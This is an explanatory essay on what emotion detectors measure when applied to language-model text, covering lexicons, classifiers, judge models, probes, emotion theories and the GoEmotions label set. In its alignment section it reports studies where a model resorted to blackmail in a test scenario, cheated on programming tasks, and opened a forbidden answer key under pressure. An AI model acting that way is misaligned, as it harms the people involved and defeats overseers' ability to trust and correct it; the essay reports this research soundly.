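# What Emotion Detection on Model Text Measures, and Which Alignment Claims It Can Support

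## How a text gets an emotion score, and what is inferred from it

Emotion detection software takes a text, such as a product review or a chat message, and returns emotion labels ("anger") or scores ("anger: 0.7"). Companies run these detectors over social media to follow opinion about their products, and public health researchers use them to study loneliness and depression. More recently, researchers have applied them to model text, which is text written by large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They have concluded from the scores that one model becomes distressed when users reject its work, that models write with less feeling than people do, or that a model's emotional reactions differ from those of some human group. People use such conclusions in arguments about AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems act as their developers and users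 intend) and in a newer debate about whether AI systems have interests of their own.

How much a score can support depends on how the detector produced it. Studies of model text rely mostly on four instruments: the lexicon, the trained classifier, the judge model and the probe. An invented example shows how they differ. A user has rejected a chatbot's second answer to a puzzle, and the chatbot replies: "I'm sorry, that is still wrong. I'll try once more." (The scores for this reply are invented too, purely as illustration.)

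### Four instruments

A lexicon is a list of words tagged with emotions. *Sentiment Analysis* (2020) describes the NRC Emotion Lexicon, which covers about 14,000 English words and gives each one ten yes-or-no marks, eight for basic emotions and two for positive and negative sentiment. To score a text, a program looks up each word, counts the hits for each emotion and usually divides by the length of the text. Suppose the list tags "sorry" with sadness and "wrong" with negative sentiment only. A ten-word reply that contains each word once then has one sadness hit and a sadness score of 10 percent. "What a sorry excuse for a puzzle" would also get a sadness hit, although "sorry" there means "poor". The NRC list also merges tags that were collected for the separate senses of a word, so a word with one sad sense counts as sad wherever it appears.

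A trained classifier learns from texts that people have labelled. For *GoEmotions*, Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues (2020) collected 58,009 Reddit comments, none longer than 30 words and punctuation marks. At least three raters, all native English speakers from India, read each comment without seeing its thread or author. They had 27 emotions plus "neutral" to choose from, and picked those they thought the writer was expressing. Which emotions are on such a list depends on the theory of emotion its creators prefer. The researchers dropped any label that only one rater had chosen for a comment, then trained BERT, an early language model that is tiny by present standards, on 80 percent of the remaining data.

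The fitting works as follows. BERT turns a comment into a list of numbers, *h*. For each emotion *k*, a final layer multiplies those numbers by a set of weights, adds a constant and squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1:

p_k = 1 / (1 + e^−(w_k · h + b_k))

Training adjusts the weights until p_k is high for comments that raters labelled *k* and low for the rest. Whoever uses the classifier then sets a threshold, often 0.5, and counts every emotion above it as present. If the invented reply scores 0.81 for remorse, 0.34 for disappointment and 0.15 for neutral, a threshold of 0.5 gives it the label remorse, and a threshold of 0.3 adds disappointment. The high remorse score is realistic, because when Demszky and colleagues looked for the words that distinguished each emotion in their data, "sorry" led the list for remorse with a score of 39, against 9 for "regret". A classifier trained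 on those comments will tend to treat an apology as remorse, regardless of who is apologising or for what.

A judge model is a language model instructed to rate emotion. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. They prompted it to find the single quote that expresses the most negative emotion, rate that quote from 0 to 10, and return it as evidence. The rubric gives "i am confused" as an example of a 1–2 and "i am going insane" as an example of a 5–6. Trying many approaches does not count as negative emotion. One of the responses scored 1–2 in their study begins "I apologize for repeatedly failing to find the correct solution", so the invented reply would probably get a 1. Because only the worst quote is rated, a long reply has more chances than a short one to include a line that raises its score. Scoring the average tone could rank the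 same replies differently.

A probe uses the internal state of the model that wrote the text rather than the wording. While a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations at each word or piece of a word. A probe is a simple function that estimates a concept's presence from those numbers, usually by measuring how far they point in a particular direction. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, found such directions by averaging a model's activations over stories about one emotion and subtracting the average over all emotions. As a simplified example, suppose there are three activations instead of the usual thousands. If the activations at the end of the reply are (0.2, 1.0, −0.5) and the direction for "desperate" is (0.6, 0.8, 0), the score is (0.2 × 0.6) + (1.0 × 0.8) + (−0.5 × 0) =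 0.92. This score means little without scores from other texts for comparison. It also depends on the whole conversation so far. The same ten words might score 0.3 after one rejection and 0.92 after seven, a difference that a lexicon, classifier or judge cannot detect if it receives only the reply.

So one mild apology is scored as 10 percent sad, 81 percent likely to be remorseful by the classifier, 1 out of 10 on negative emotion by the judge, and 0.92 on desperation. These scores don't contradict each other, so an author can choose to cite the classifier to describe the model as contrite or the judge to describe it as calm.

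### What a score could stand for

A modest reading of an emotion score is that the text contains emotion words. To establish this, a researcher needs only the text, a published word list and some care over word senses. Mohammad, who built the NRC lists, advises users to keep to this reading in *Practical and Ethical Considerations in the Effective use of Emotion and Sentiment Lexicons* (2020). For example, they should write that the use of anger words grew by 20 percent, rather than that anger grew by 20 percent. He also advises them to compare large samples and not to draw conclusions about a single sentence from its word tags.

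Perceived emotion is the emotion that readers attribute to a text or its author, and studies measure it by asking readers. It can be present without any emotion words. *Whether, Not Which* (Keeman, 2026) opens with a kitchen table set for two, one plate untouched, the coffee cold, a photo and a small urn across from the woman's seat. People recognise grief at once, but a keyword count finds no emotion words and one stray hit for "cold". The invented apology may well be the reverse case, an emotion word that few readers would take for emotion. Readers also disagree. At least two raters shared a label on 94 percent of the GoEmotions comments, but three or more did so on only 31 percent. With enough raters, the averages become stable. *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues, 2026) collected over 7,000 ratings of model text from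 190 people and found high agreement between raters. In principle, then, a study of model text can measure perceived emotion directly.

Felt emotion is what the author felt while writing. For a human author, the usual evidence is the author's own report, ideally from the same moment. Most datasets use labels from other people, which are no substitute for that report. In *Ethics Sheet for Automatic Emotion Recognition and Sentiment Analysis*, Mohammad (2021) concludes that detectors capture at best what a writer is trying to convey or what a reader perceives, and that nobody should present them as revealing a person's emotional state. Felt emotion is even harder to establish for a language model, because its report about its feelings is more model text, shaped by the same training as the text in question.

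Lastly, a score might stand for an internal state that drives behaviour. Sofroniew and colleagues call this a functional emotion, meaning a pattern of behaviour like that of a person in an emotion, driven by an internal representation of that emotion. They add that it does not imply subjective experience. Evidence for a functional emotion has to come from intervention, or at least from predicting conduct. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, a plain-language account of the same research, reports that an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 resorted to blackmail in 22 percent of runs of a test scenario. The rate rose when the researchers artificially strengthened the "desperate" direction in the model's activations. This showed that the representation affected the model's behaviour, which could not have been established by reading its output alone.

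### How wrong a detector can be

Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures what its users say it measures. Keeman's comparison is a depression screening test that detects only patients who say "I am depressed". Such a test could be perfectly consistent and still be useless for detecting depression. Consistency is easier to demonstrate, which is perhaps why papers report it more often. Soligo and colleagues had a second model, GPT-5-mini, re-score 260 responses, and 78 percent of its ratings fell within one point of the original judge's. This is good evidence that the two language models apply the rubric similarly, but it doesn't show whether human readers would do the same, or whether the rubric measures distress or only distressed vocabulary.

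Once a study has defined its target, such as remorse as readers perceive it, researchers can count the detector's errors. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of true cases the detector catches. Specificity is the share of non-cases it leaves unmarked. Precision is the share of its positive labels that are right. The F1 score combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR / (P + R) and runs from 0 to 1. The table applies these measures to two invented collections. The counts in the forum column reproduce the precision, sensitivity and F1 that the GoEmotions classifier achieved on remorse.

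| | 1,000 forum comments | 1,000 chatbot replies |
|---|---|---|
| Remorseful, according to readers | 100 | 20 |
| Correctly labelled "remorse" | 88 | 18 |
| Wrongly labelled "remorse" | 78 | 294 |
| Sensitivity | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Specificity | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| Precision | 0.53 | 0.06 |
| F1 | 0.66 | 0.11 |
| Share of texts labelled "remorse" | 16.6% | 31.2% |

The error rates differ between the two columns because the texts differ, which is called domain shift. In this example, the classifier learned from people who mostly meant "sorry", but chatbots say it as a courtesy, so specificity falls from 0.91 to 0.70. Judging by the last row alone, the chatbot would seem nearly twice as remorseful as the forum, but readers find it only a fifth as remorseful. The error rates produce this false gap even though sensitivity is high in both columns.

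Real F1 scores are low enough for this to happen. The GoEmotions classifier averaged 0.46 across its labels, from 0.86 for gratitude down to 0 for grief, and *Emo Pillars* (2025) raised the average to 0.54. Scores are low partly because some emotions have few examples. *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* (November 2026), which still uses the same Reddit comments, reports 12,823 neutral examples in its training data and 39 of grief. F1 also ignores non-cases that the detector correctly leaves unflagged, so a published F1 does not give an evaluator the specificity, which was the problem in the table. Even a perfect F1 would only mean that the classifier reproduces its raters' labels, which record perceived emotion.

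### From a score to a claim about alignment

Some claims are about whether a model's emotions match those of people. Affective alignment is the similarity between the emotions detected in a model's text and those detected in a human group's text. Using it to support such a claim requires assuming that the detector errs at the same rates on both kinds of text and that both writers were doing the same task. *Lost Before Translation* (Ghafouri and Ferrara, 2026) passed texts through chains of 100 relays, each a fresh copy of Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash, and found that emotional intensity faded. Human readers also reported less emotional resonance, so the finding does not depend on a detector alone. But each copy had instructions to share "the important parts" of what it received. A person with that instruction might also drop the feeling and keep the facts, so without human chains for comparison,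 the result is little evidence of how models differ from people.

Another claim is that a model is emotionally stable under pressure. Soligo and colleagues rejected models' answers up to seven times in a row. In these longest conversations, over 70 percent of runs with Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, scored 5 or higher, against under 1 percent for every model outside the Gemma and Gemini families. This is hard to dispute as a result about expressed emotion, the emotion conveyed by the wording. A claim of stability also assumes that the tests cover the pressures that matter and that a model which writes calmly also acts steadily. Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, give a reason to doubt the second assumption. They rejected the same Gemma model's answers and then gave it chances to break rules, for instance by opening a forbidden answer key.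 Probe readings for frustration and desperation predicted the rule-breaking, with each rise of one standard deviation going with about 30 percent higher odds, but the judge model's frustration score did not predict it. This was a secondary analysis on a single model, so the evidence is limited.

Inferring a model's internal state from its wording assumes, often without saying so, that the two rise and fall together, even in a model whose training rewarded composure. The evidence so far is mixed. Soligo and colleagues trained Gemma to answer calmly and found that internal signs of negative emotion fell along with the outward ones. In Anthropic's experiments on cheating in programming tasks, however, wording and internal state did not always match. Weakening the "calm" direction produced cheating with capitalised outbursts, while strengthening "desperate" produced just as much cheating, in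 some cases with reasoning that read as composed and methodical. Calm text is therefore weak evidence of a calm internal state. Inferring emotion from a probe reading requires the further assumption that the probe's direction represents emotion. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) points out that a direction labelled "desperate" may instead track the model's representation of its situation (no time left, no honest solution) and overlap with emotion only because people describe such situations in emotional terms.

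The strongest claim is that a model's distress matters morally. It requires that events can go well or badly for the model, and that the detected state is bad for it. Philosophers disagree about what wellbeing requires; Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, whom Jhaveri and colleagues cite, argue that a system might have it without being conscious. Emotion scores do not help settle this. Soligo and colleagues say their behavioural evidence cannot distinguish coherent internal states from role-play or patterns learned from training data. They cut the share of high-frustration responses from 35 to 0.3 percent by training on 280 pairs of example answers. The score would have dropped just as far whether the training relieved a distressed system, stopped it from expressing distress, or changed the style of a system that never felt anything.

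Xiao and colleagues turn this into a general objection about construct validity. They argue that a model and the indicators of its welfare come out of the same development process, so ordinary training decisions can create or erase the evidence, and there is no independent failure that would reveal a bad measure. Jhaveri and colleagues reply that the functional states they study exist only insofar as they help explain behaviour, and that a measure can be discarded if it fails to predict behaviour. This is a good answer if the aim is to predict when a model will break rules. But it leaves moral status out of the definition, so it doesn't help anyone infer moral status from a frustration score.

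## Theories of emotion and the label sets built on them

Checking an emotion detector's accuracy requires knowing which labels are correct, and psychologists have disagreed about that for decades. Some hold that anger and fear are separate biological responses. Others see them as regions in a continuous space of feeling, judgments about a situation, or categories that people learn from those around them. Anyone who builds a labelled dataset has to adopt one of these views, or combine several, when choosing the labels for raters. A classifier trained on the dataset can then return only those labels.

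### Basic emotions

Ekman (1992), in *An Argument for Basic Emotions*, holds that a small number of separate emotions evolved because each helped our ancestors deal with a recurring problem, such as danger or loss. He concentrates on anger, fear, sadness, enjoyment, disgust and surprise. He attributes nine characteristics to these emotions, including a universal signal, distinctive physiology, quick onset, short duration and unbidden occurrence, meaning that people don't choose to have them. He treats each emotion as a family of related states. The anger family, for example, has more than 60 facial expressions, all with the brows lowered and drawn together. Ekman does not think the borders between families are fuzzy.

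Ekman's best evidence is that people in literate and preliterate cultures largely agree on which facial expressions signal anger, fear, enjoyment, sadness and disgust, though the evidence for surprise is weaker. Ortony and Turner objected in 1990 that no sense of "basic" held up, and that the belief in basic emotions might be "an article of faith". *Don't give up on basic emotions* quotes that phrase before defending the theory. Ortony and Turner also stressed that theorists propose different lists. Ekman replies that the lists overlap far more than they acknowledge, and that many emotion words name variations within a family. On that view, annoyance is a mild form of anger and doesn't need its own place on the list.

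Plutchik's version has Ekman's six emotions plus trust and anticipation, arranged on a wheel with opposites facing each other. Neighbouring emotions blend, so joy and trust together make love. The NRC lexicon uses these eight emotions.

If a theory of this kind is correct, an emotion label can be right or wrong, because the writer either was or wasn't afraid. But Ekman's theory supports text detection less than his list's popularity suggests. His evidence concerns faces, and he warns that there is no reason to expect ordinary language to represent the emotion families perfectly. The emotions he describes also start involuntarily and pass quickly, whereas a writer can choose and revise every word.

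### Valence and arousal

*A Circumplex Model of Affect* (Russell, 1980) describes feelings with two scales: valence, which runs from unpleasant to pleasant, and arousal, which runs from sleepy to highly activated. Russell asked 36 students to sort 28 words into eight categories and to arrange the categories in a circle so that similar feelings were neighbours. He then used the sorting to calculate an angle for each word, with pleasure at 0° and arousal at 90°. "Happy" was at 7.8°, "tense" at 92.8°, "sad" at 207.5° and "calm" at 316.2°. On a circle of radius 1, the cosine of the angle gives valence and the sine gives arousal, so "sad" has a valence of −0.89 and an arousal of −0.46.

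Two other methods produced nearly the same map, and each version accounted for 94 or 95 percent of the variance in the others. Barrett and Russell (1999), in *The Structure of Current Affect*, report that the two dimensions also appear in self-reports, in emotion words across many cultures and in ratings of faces.

An obvious problem with Russell's two-dimensional model is that it places "afraid" and "angry" close together, although frightened people tend to back off and angry people tend to attack. Russell answers that further dimensions describe beliefs about an emotion's causes or consequences, rather than the emotion itself. His own data partly support the objection. When 343 students rated how they felt that day, two components explained 45.8 percent of the variance. With five components, "angry" and "annoyed" formed their own component, and "afraid" was grouped with "alarmed" and "astonished"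 in another. But the three extra components together explained only another 13.1 percent.

The sorting also showed that people use these words loosely. The 36 students spread "angry" over five of the eight categories. Russell concludes that each emotion word names a fuzzy set, to which a feeling can belong to any degree between 0 and 1. If so, raters will disagree about texts near a border even if none of them is wrong, and a detector that confuses fear with anger has made only a small error. That error may still matter to an evaluator, who would worry about a frightened model and an angry one for different reasons.

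### Appraisal

Appraisal theorists explain an emotion by how a person evaluates an event against their own goals. Lazarus, whom Ekman quotes, ties emotions to "core relational themes" such as facing an immediate danger or suffering an irrevocable loss. Stein and Trabasso separate anger from fear, which Russell's map puts together. In anger, someone has caused the loss of a goal, while in fear, the person expects to fail to achieve one. Scherer breaks the evaluation into a series of checks on whether the event matters, what it means for the person's goals, whether they can cope, and how it fits their norms. Differences in evaluation explain why a cancelled exam delights one student and upsets another who had prepared for it.

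Zajonc argued in 1980 that people can like or dislike something before they have worked out what it is, which seems to leave no time for an appraisal. Lazarus replied that appraisals can be fast and unconscious, and Ekman's list of characteristics also includes automatic appraisal. This saves the theory, but it is hard to show that an unconscious appraisal took place except by pointing to the emotion it is supposed to explain.

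Appraisal theory predicts that a description of events can convey emotion without any emotion words, as in Keeman's scene with the table laid for two and the urn, and that labeling a text will often require facts about the writer. For example, "I got the job in Leeds" may be good news or mean the end of a relationship. An appraisal theorist would also worry less that a "desperate" probe may only track the model's situation, because treating a situation as hopeless is a large part of desperation.

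### Constructed emotion

In *Are Emotions Natural Kinds?*, Barrett (2006) argues that the evidence does not support the assumption, shared by scientists and laypeople, that anger, sadness and fear are natural kinds, meaning categories with their own causal mechanisms and observable properties. She proposes instead that people start from a basic feeling of valence and arousal and use learned concepts to categorise it as an emotion such as anger or fear. In her 2017 version of the theory, which *Using the theory of constructed emotion* summarises, an emotion is "the brain's best guess", based on bodily signals, past experience and social context. On this account, a person could experience a pounding heart as excitement before a race or as dread before a biopsy.

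The main argument for this view is that, despite a long search, brain imaging, physiological measures and facial coding have not produced an agreed fingerprint for any specific emotion, although some researchers read the imaging evidence differently. Barrett and colleagues later found similar variability in a review of facial expressions. But the lack of fingerprints might only mean that the everyday categories are badly drawn. Scarantino makes this argument in *How to define emotions scientifically*. He agrees that words like "anger" do not name natural kinds, and proposes to look for discrete kinds of emotion under heavily revised categories.

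van Heijst, Kret and Ploeger (2023), in *Basic Emotions or Constructed Emotions*, tried to make peace by sorting out which questions each theory answers. Barrett and colleagues turned the offer down in *The Theory of Constructed Emotion* (2025). As they describe the proposal, basic emotion theory would explain states of the body and their own theory would explain the feelings that arise from those states. They reply that this split misrepresents the theory, whose subject was never feelings alone. Rolls has a different complaint in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*: Barrett relies too heavily on bodily signals, and emotions are better understood as states that rewards and punishers produce.

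Ekman, Scarantino and Barrett all distrust everyday emotion words as a guide to the biology of emotion, which remains unsettled. Text detectors return these same words. If Barrett is right, a further problem is that a label a reader assigns without context mostly reflects how that reader usually categorises such sentences.

### Twenty-seven categories with blurred borders

Cowen and Keltner (2017) proposed a view between Ekman's and Russell's. They took 34 emotion categories from earlier theorists and searched the web for short videos likely to evoke each one, collecting 2,185 clips. Viewers said which of the 34 they felt, and a separate group rated the clips on 14 scales such as valence and arousal. *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization in the human brain*, which reuses the data, reports 853 participants, with 9 to 17 people choosing categories for each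 clip. Cowen and Keltner then looked for patterns of response that recurred in separate halves of the ratings. They found 27 distinct categories joined by gradients, such as one from anxiety to fear, and reported that categories captured people's experiences better than the scales did.

The choice of clips probably affected this result, since the researchers had searched for videos to fit their categories. *Investigating the Structure of Emotion*, a review of such methods, reports a related objection from Barrett and colleagues that the analysis favours finding whatever categories the researchers specified in advance. Cowen and his co-workers also found many dimensions in responses to music, artworks and voices, but they used a similar analysis, so the same objection applies. The review contrasts their work with a study by Han and Adolphs, who used different methods and reached widely different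 conclusions about the dimensions. The number 27 therefore depends partly on the procedure, even if people do distinguish more than six emotions.

### How theory entered GoEmotions

Cowen was also a co-author of GoEmotions, whose labels started from Cowen and Keltner's categories. Demszky and colleagues combined these with Ekman's, then had raters label 3,000 comments in a first pilot and 2,000 in a second. Raters could also suggest missing emotions. After the pilots, Demszky and colleagues added desire, disappointment, pride, realization, relief and remorse. They removed boredom, doubt, heartbroken, indifference and calmness because raters seldom chose them or could not agree on them.

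These decisions affect what the resulting classifiers can detect in model text. A GoEmotions classifier can label a chatbot's apology as remorse because the raters in the pilots wanted that label. It has no label for calmness, so it will classify a composed reply to an insult as neutral or as whichever available emotion the wording resembles.

The researchers also shaped how often each emotion occurs in the dataset. They started with Reddit comments posted between 2005 and January 2019. Reddit's users are disproportionately young and male. The researchers dropped forums where a pilot classifier found more than 30 percent neutral comments, and removed some comments with the most common predicted emotions. The final sample came from 482 forums. Its emotion frequencies therefore do not show how often people on Reddit, or anywhere else, express each emotion.

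Each comment went to three of the project's 82 raters, or to five if the first three had no label in common. To measure agreement on an emotion, Demszky and colleagues report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches that would happen by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of comments on which two raters agree, and p_e is the share expected if they labelled at random at their usual rates. Suppose two raters each mark 10 of 100 comments as angry, and 4 of these are the same comments. They agree on those 4 and on the 84 that neither marked, so p_o is 0.88. Their expected agreement by chance, p_e, is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82. Kappa is then (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.33, even though the raters agreed on 88 percent of the comments. In the real data, kappa was 0.31 for anger, 0.75 for gratitude, 0.36 for remorse and 0.10 for grief. Raters agreed most on emotions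 signalled by obvious words, such as "thanks" for gratitude or "lol" for amusement.

Demszky and colleagues defend their 27 labels by analyzing which patterns of judgment hold up across raters. All 27 possible dimensions did, so raters were not using any two labels interchangeably. But raters can tell labels apart even if the labels aren't the natural divisions of emotion. The same data also look much as Russell would expect: annoyance clusters with anger, nervousness with fear, and the largest clusters correspond to positive and negative sentiment.

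With coarser labels, the classifier's average F1 rose from 0.46 on the full set to 0.64 on six groups named after Ekman's emotions, and to 0.69 with only positive, negative, ambiguous and neutral. Most of this gain probably comes from more lenient scoring. For example, mistaking annoyance for anger is an error on the full set but counts as correct on the six-group set because both emotions are in the same group.

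### Audits of the labels

Surge AI, a company that sells data labelling, asked its own workers whether the labels on 1,000 random GoEmotions comments were reasonably accurate. They found serious errors in 308. The Next Web (2022) reported that a significant portion of the comments were mislabelled. In Surge AI's examples, GoEmotions labels "daaaaaamn girl!" as anger, "hell yeah my brother" as annoyance, and "Yay, cold McDonald's. My favorite." as love. The company blames the errors on a lack of context and on the use of raters in India, whom it considers unfamiliar with American slang and politics.

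The 30 percent figure is rough because Surge AI had a commercial reason to find errors, and its post omits how many people checked each comment and how much they agreed. What counts as an error also depends on the theory. If emotions are discrete states with typical signs, the American readers may have identified them better. A constructionist could say that the two groups of readers interpreted the same words according to different habits. That explanation is plausible for a borderline case between annoyance and disapproval, but not for the McDonald's example, where the rater missed the sarcasm.

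Missing context is harder to fix. Yang and colleagues (2023), cited in *Emo Pillars*, found that more labels fit a GoEmotions comment when readers lack its context. *Context Unlocks Emotions* (2023) used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to identify comments without enough context, then generated context and appended it to them. The generated context may make a comment easier to classify, but it isn't evidence of what was happening in the original thread. *SHALA-LLM* (2026) uses the individual raters' answers and keeps the distribution of their labels, so a comment can be, say, two-thirds annoyance and one-third amusement. This suits a fuzzy or constructed view of emotion better than a single label does, but the paper merges the labels into Ekman's six categories because distributions over 27 would be too sparse.

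### The same text under different label sets

The merging can change what a study finds. Suppose a chatbot replies to a user: "That isn't right, but thanks for showing your working. Why did you choose 12?" Readers with the full GoEmotions list might mark disapproval, gratitude and curiosity. The six-group version puts disapproval under anger, every positive emotion under joy and every ambiguous one, including curiosity and confusion, under surprise. (The reply and its scores are invented, but the grouping is the one that Demszky and colleagues use.)

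| Label set | Result for the reply | How a study might describe it |
|---|---|---|
| 27 emotions | disapproval, gratitude, curiosity | a polite correction |
| Six groups | anger, joy, surprise | emotionally volatile |
| Valence and arousal, from −1 to 1 | valence 0.1, arousal −0.2 | close to neutral |

Comparisons between models can reverse in the same way. Suppose that, out of 100 replies each, model A writes 20 that express disapproval and 2 that express anger, while model B writes 5 that express disapproval and 10 that express anger. Under the full label set, B has five times as many angry replies as A. Under the six-group set, A has more, 22 to 15, because disapproval is counted as anger.

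Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) grouped the same labels differently in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, which compared readers' labels with writers' own. They merged the labels into seven groups and gave love a separate one, on the grounds that nobody has established a universal set of basic emotions.

Datasets that share a label name may still measure different things. In *Fear Is Not Always Fear*, Öhman and Koufakou (2026) compared GoEmotions with XED, a set of film subtitles labelled with Plutchik's eight emotions, and BRIGHTER, a set of social media posts. They trained one model with a separate output layer for each dataset, so that every text received three fear scores. On the same 2,765 posts, the BRIGHTER layer labelled 70.8 percent as fearful and the GoEmotions layer labelled 7.6 percent.

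The frequency of each label in the training data explains much more of the gap between the fear scores than the longer label list does. GoEmotions has a separate "nervousness" label that could take texts away from "fear", but merging the two reduced the average gap only from 0.517 to 0.507 at best, on a scale from 0 to 1. Across 30 comparisons, correcting for label frequency alone halved the average gap, from 0.193 to 0.096. The two layers also ranked the posts by fear in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means an identical order. It is therefore safer to claim that some of a model's replies are more fearful than others than to claim that 8 percent of them are fearful, because that percentage depends heavily on the detector's training data.

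Detectors can also disagree on how they rank texts. For surprise, the XED and BRIGHTER layers had a rank correlation of only 0.33. The line "My eye is black, my head hurts, but I'm happy, I won" came near the 77th percentile in one ranking and the 5th in the other. When Öhman and Koufakou compared tweets from 2016 and 2017, the BRIGHTER layer found more surprise in 2016 and the XED layer found more in 2017, even after they had converted the scores to ranks. A researcher who had used only one of the detectors would have had no sign of a problem. Human labels differed by only 0.3 percentage points between the years, too little to show which detector was right. The three datasets differ in their texts, raters, instructions and label lists, so the study cannot show which of these caused the disagreement.

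### Do models favour one theory?

Ogg, Ashcraft and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli*, had language models rate words and pictures that people had already rated. They ran each model 20 times per task, asking it, for example, to rate the word "respectful" for happiness from 1 to 5. "Aligned" in the title means only that the two sets of ratings correlate. On the word set, GPT-4o's average ratings correlated with people's at 0.89 to 0.93 for the emotion categories, 0.90 for valence and 0.79 for arousal. Across all models and materials, the correlations were weakest for arousal, at 0.59 to 0.81.

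Valence matched about as well as the categories did, so the apparent advantage for Ekman over Russell comes entirely from arousal. People may also be less consistent about arousal, which would limit how well any rater could match them. Russell estimated the reliability of a single self-report question at 0.51 for pleasure and 0.32 for arousal, although averaging over many raters, as in the word ratings, reduces such noise. A model that learned from human writing could also match people's category ratings because people write about happiness and fear far more than about arousal. That would be a fact about language, compatible with all the theories. Ogg and colleagues leave open whether the pattern reflects the nature of emotion or how the models were trained.

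The result is more useful for choosing a judge model. GPT-4o can approximate the average person's rating of an isolated word or picture, which is encouraging, but rating a long conversation is much harder. On every scale, the models' ratings also varied less between runs than people's ratings did between individuals. Running a judge model 20 times is therefore a poor substitute for asking 20 readers, especially if the readers' disagreement is part of what there is to measure, as Russell and Barrett would expect.

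## Detector labels compared with what writers report

The labels in GoEmotions and similar datasets record readers' impressions of a text, and a judge model's labels are in effect one more reading of it. Researchers need the writer's own account to check whether these readings are right about the writer, and a few studies have collected it.

### Authors labelling their own posts

Li and colleagues recruited 123 social media users in the United States, who submitted screenshots of their own posts from the past year. The users labelled their posts with the GoEmotions list of 27 emotions plus "neutral", choosing as many labels as they liked. This produced 729 usable posts, over half of them with images. Six strangers labelled each post from the same list. Three shared the writer's age group, gender and race, and three differed from the writer on at least two of these. Five language models, including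 GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (both long superseded), labelled the same screenshots.

The researchers took a majority vote within each group of annotators and scored the result against the author's labels:

| Labels from | Precision | Recall | F1, 28 labels | F1, seven groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who shared the author's demographics | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| Other people | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
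| Language models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.54 |

These scores are poor. Cohen's kappa ranged from 0, which is no better than chance, to 0.45, depending on the emotion. Scores were relatively high for anger, love and sadness, and lowest for realization, relief and approval. Merging the labels into seven groups improved the scores, but the best F1 was still only 0.54, so confusion between similar emotions, such as joy and excitement, explains only some of the annotators' errors.

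The language models scored higher than the human annotators on F1, recall and kappa, but their precision was no better than that of annotators who shared the author's demographics. The models tended to mark more emotions per post, and they labeled only 0.1 percent of posts neutral, compared with 6.3 percent for the authors themselves. This is a concern for anyone using a judge model to decide whether a text contains any emotion.

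Voting probably accounts for some of the differences between groups. With three annotators, a label needs two votes, so if each person picks a different emotion, the post gets no label and an F1 of 0. The median F1 per post was 0 for annotators who differed demographically from the post's author and 0.29 for those who were similar. When Li and colleagues scored annotators individually, the averages were 0.28 for those who differed and 0.30 for those who were similar, so sharing the author's demographics helps only slightly. Voting may also have favored the language models, which agreed with each other more than people did and so lost fewer labels. Telling the models the author's age, gender and race made almost no difference.

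Annotators did best when the author had expressed the emotion explicitly, with a word like "happy" or a phrase like "thank you". They did badly on posts such as "Introducing Toki!:) He's a ringneck dove.", which its author had labelled with love, excitement and optimism. Some authors chose "neutral" for posts that contained plainly emotional language. Two of the researchers checked the authors' labels and flagged 9.2 percent as impossible to justify from the post. They kept these labels in the analysis because no outsider can verify what an author felt. This was right because dropping them would have removed many of the cases that readers get wrong.

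Li and colleagues describe their target as authors' "private states", but their survey asked authors which emotions they believed the post expressed. Someone who wrote a cheerful birthday message on a miserable day should have ticked joy. The study therefore compares the author's reading of a post with another reading of it, and does not test whether anyone can detect what the author felt. If anything, this makes the low scores more worrying, because agreeing on what a post expresses ought to be easier than guessing what its author felt. But nobody knows how high the scores could have gone, since an author who labelled the same post twice, months after writing it, might not choose the same emotions both times.

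### Reports made in the moment

El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) came closer to felt emotion in *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, but they studied speech and transcripts rather than writing. They used two collections of recordings whose speakers had rated their own valence and activation (another name for arousal). In MuSE, people gave 273 unscripted monologues and rated themselves straight after each one. In IEMOCAP, actors performed conversations and rated themselves later, after watching the recordings.

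The researchers measured agreement with the concordance correlation coefficient, which is 1 when two sets of ratings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. Unlike an ordinary correlation, it also falls if one set is consistently higher than the other. The coefficient between the actors and outside observers was 0.78 for valence and 0.56 for activation. The coefficient between the MuSE speakers and observers was 0.30 for valence and −0.04 for activation.

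El-Tawil and colleagues think the timing of the ratings is the likely reason. A person watching a recording of themselves has much of the same evidence as any other viewer. The actors were also performing, which presumably made their emotions easier to see, so timing may not explain the whole gap. The writers in Li and colleagues' study were in a similar position to the actors, since they were rereading posts that were up to a year old. Their labels might have matched the annotators' even less if they had labeled the posts while writing them.

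Detectors show the same gap. El-Tawil and colleagues trained several on podcast clips labelled by observers, then tested them on MuSE. Two text-based detectors scored 0.62 and 0.64 against observers' valence ratings, but only 0.32 and 0.31 against the speakers' own. For activation, an audio-based detector scored 0.48 against observers' ratings and 0.03 against speakers'. A developer who tested only against observers would see only the higher scores and might reasonably think the detector worked. Part of the drop may come from observers rating segments of about 12 seconds while speakers rated whole monologues of about two minutes. But averaging a detector's predictions over each monologue did not close the gap.

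The model's valence predictions matched speakers' ratings much better on MuSE monologues whose content seemed to matter personally to the speaker. The researchers had gpt-oss-20B, an open model from OpenAI, rate this from 1 to 5 for each recording. Agreement was 0.8 on monologues rated 5 and near zero on those rated 1 or 2. Perhaps people show their feelings more clearly when the subject matters to them.

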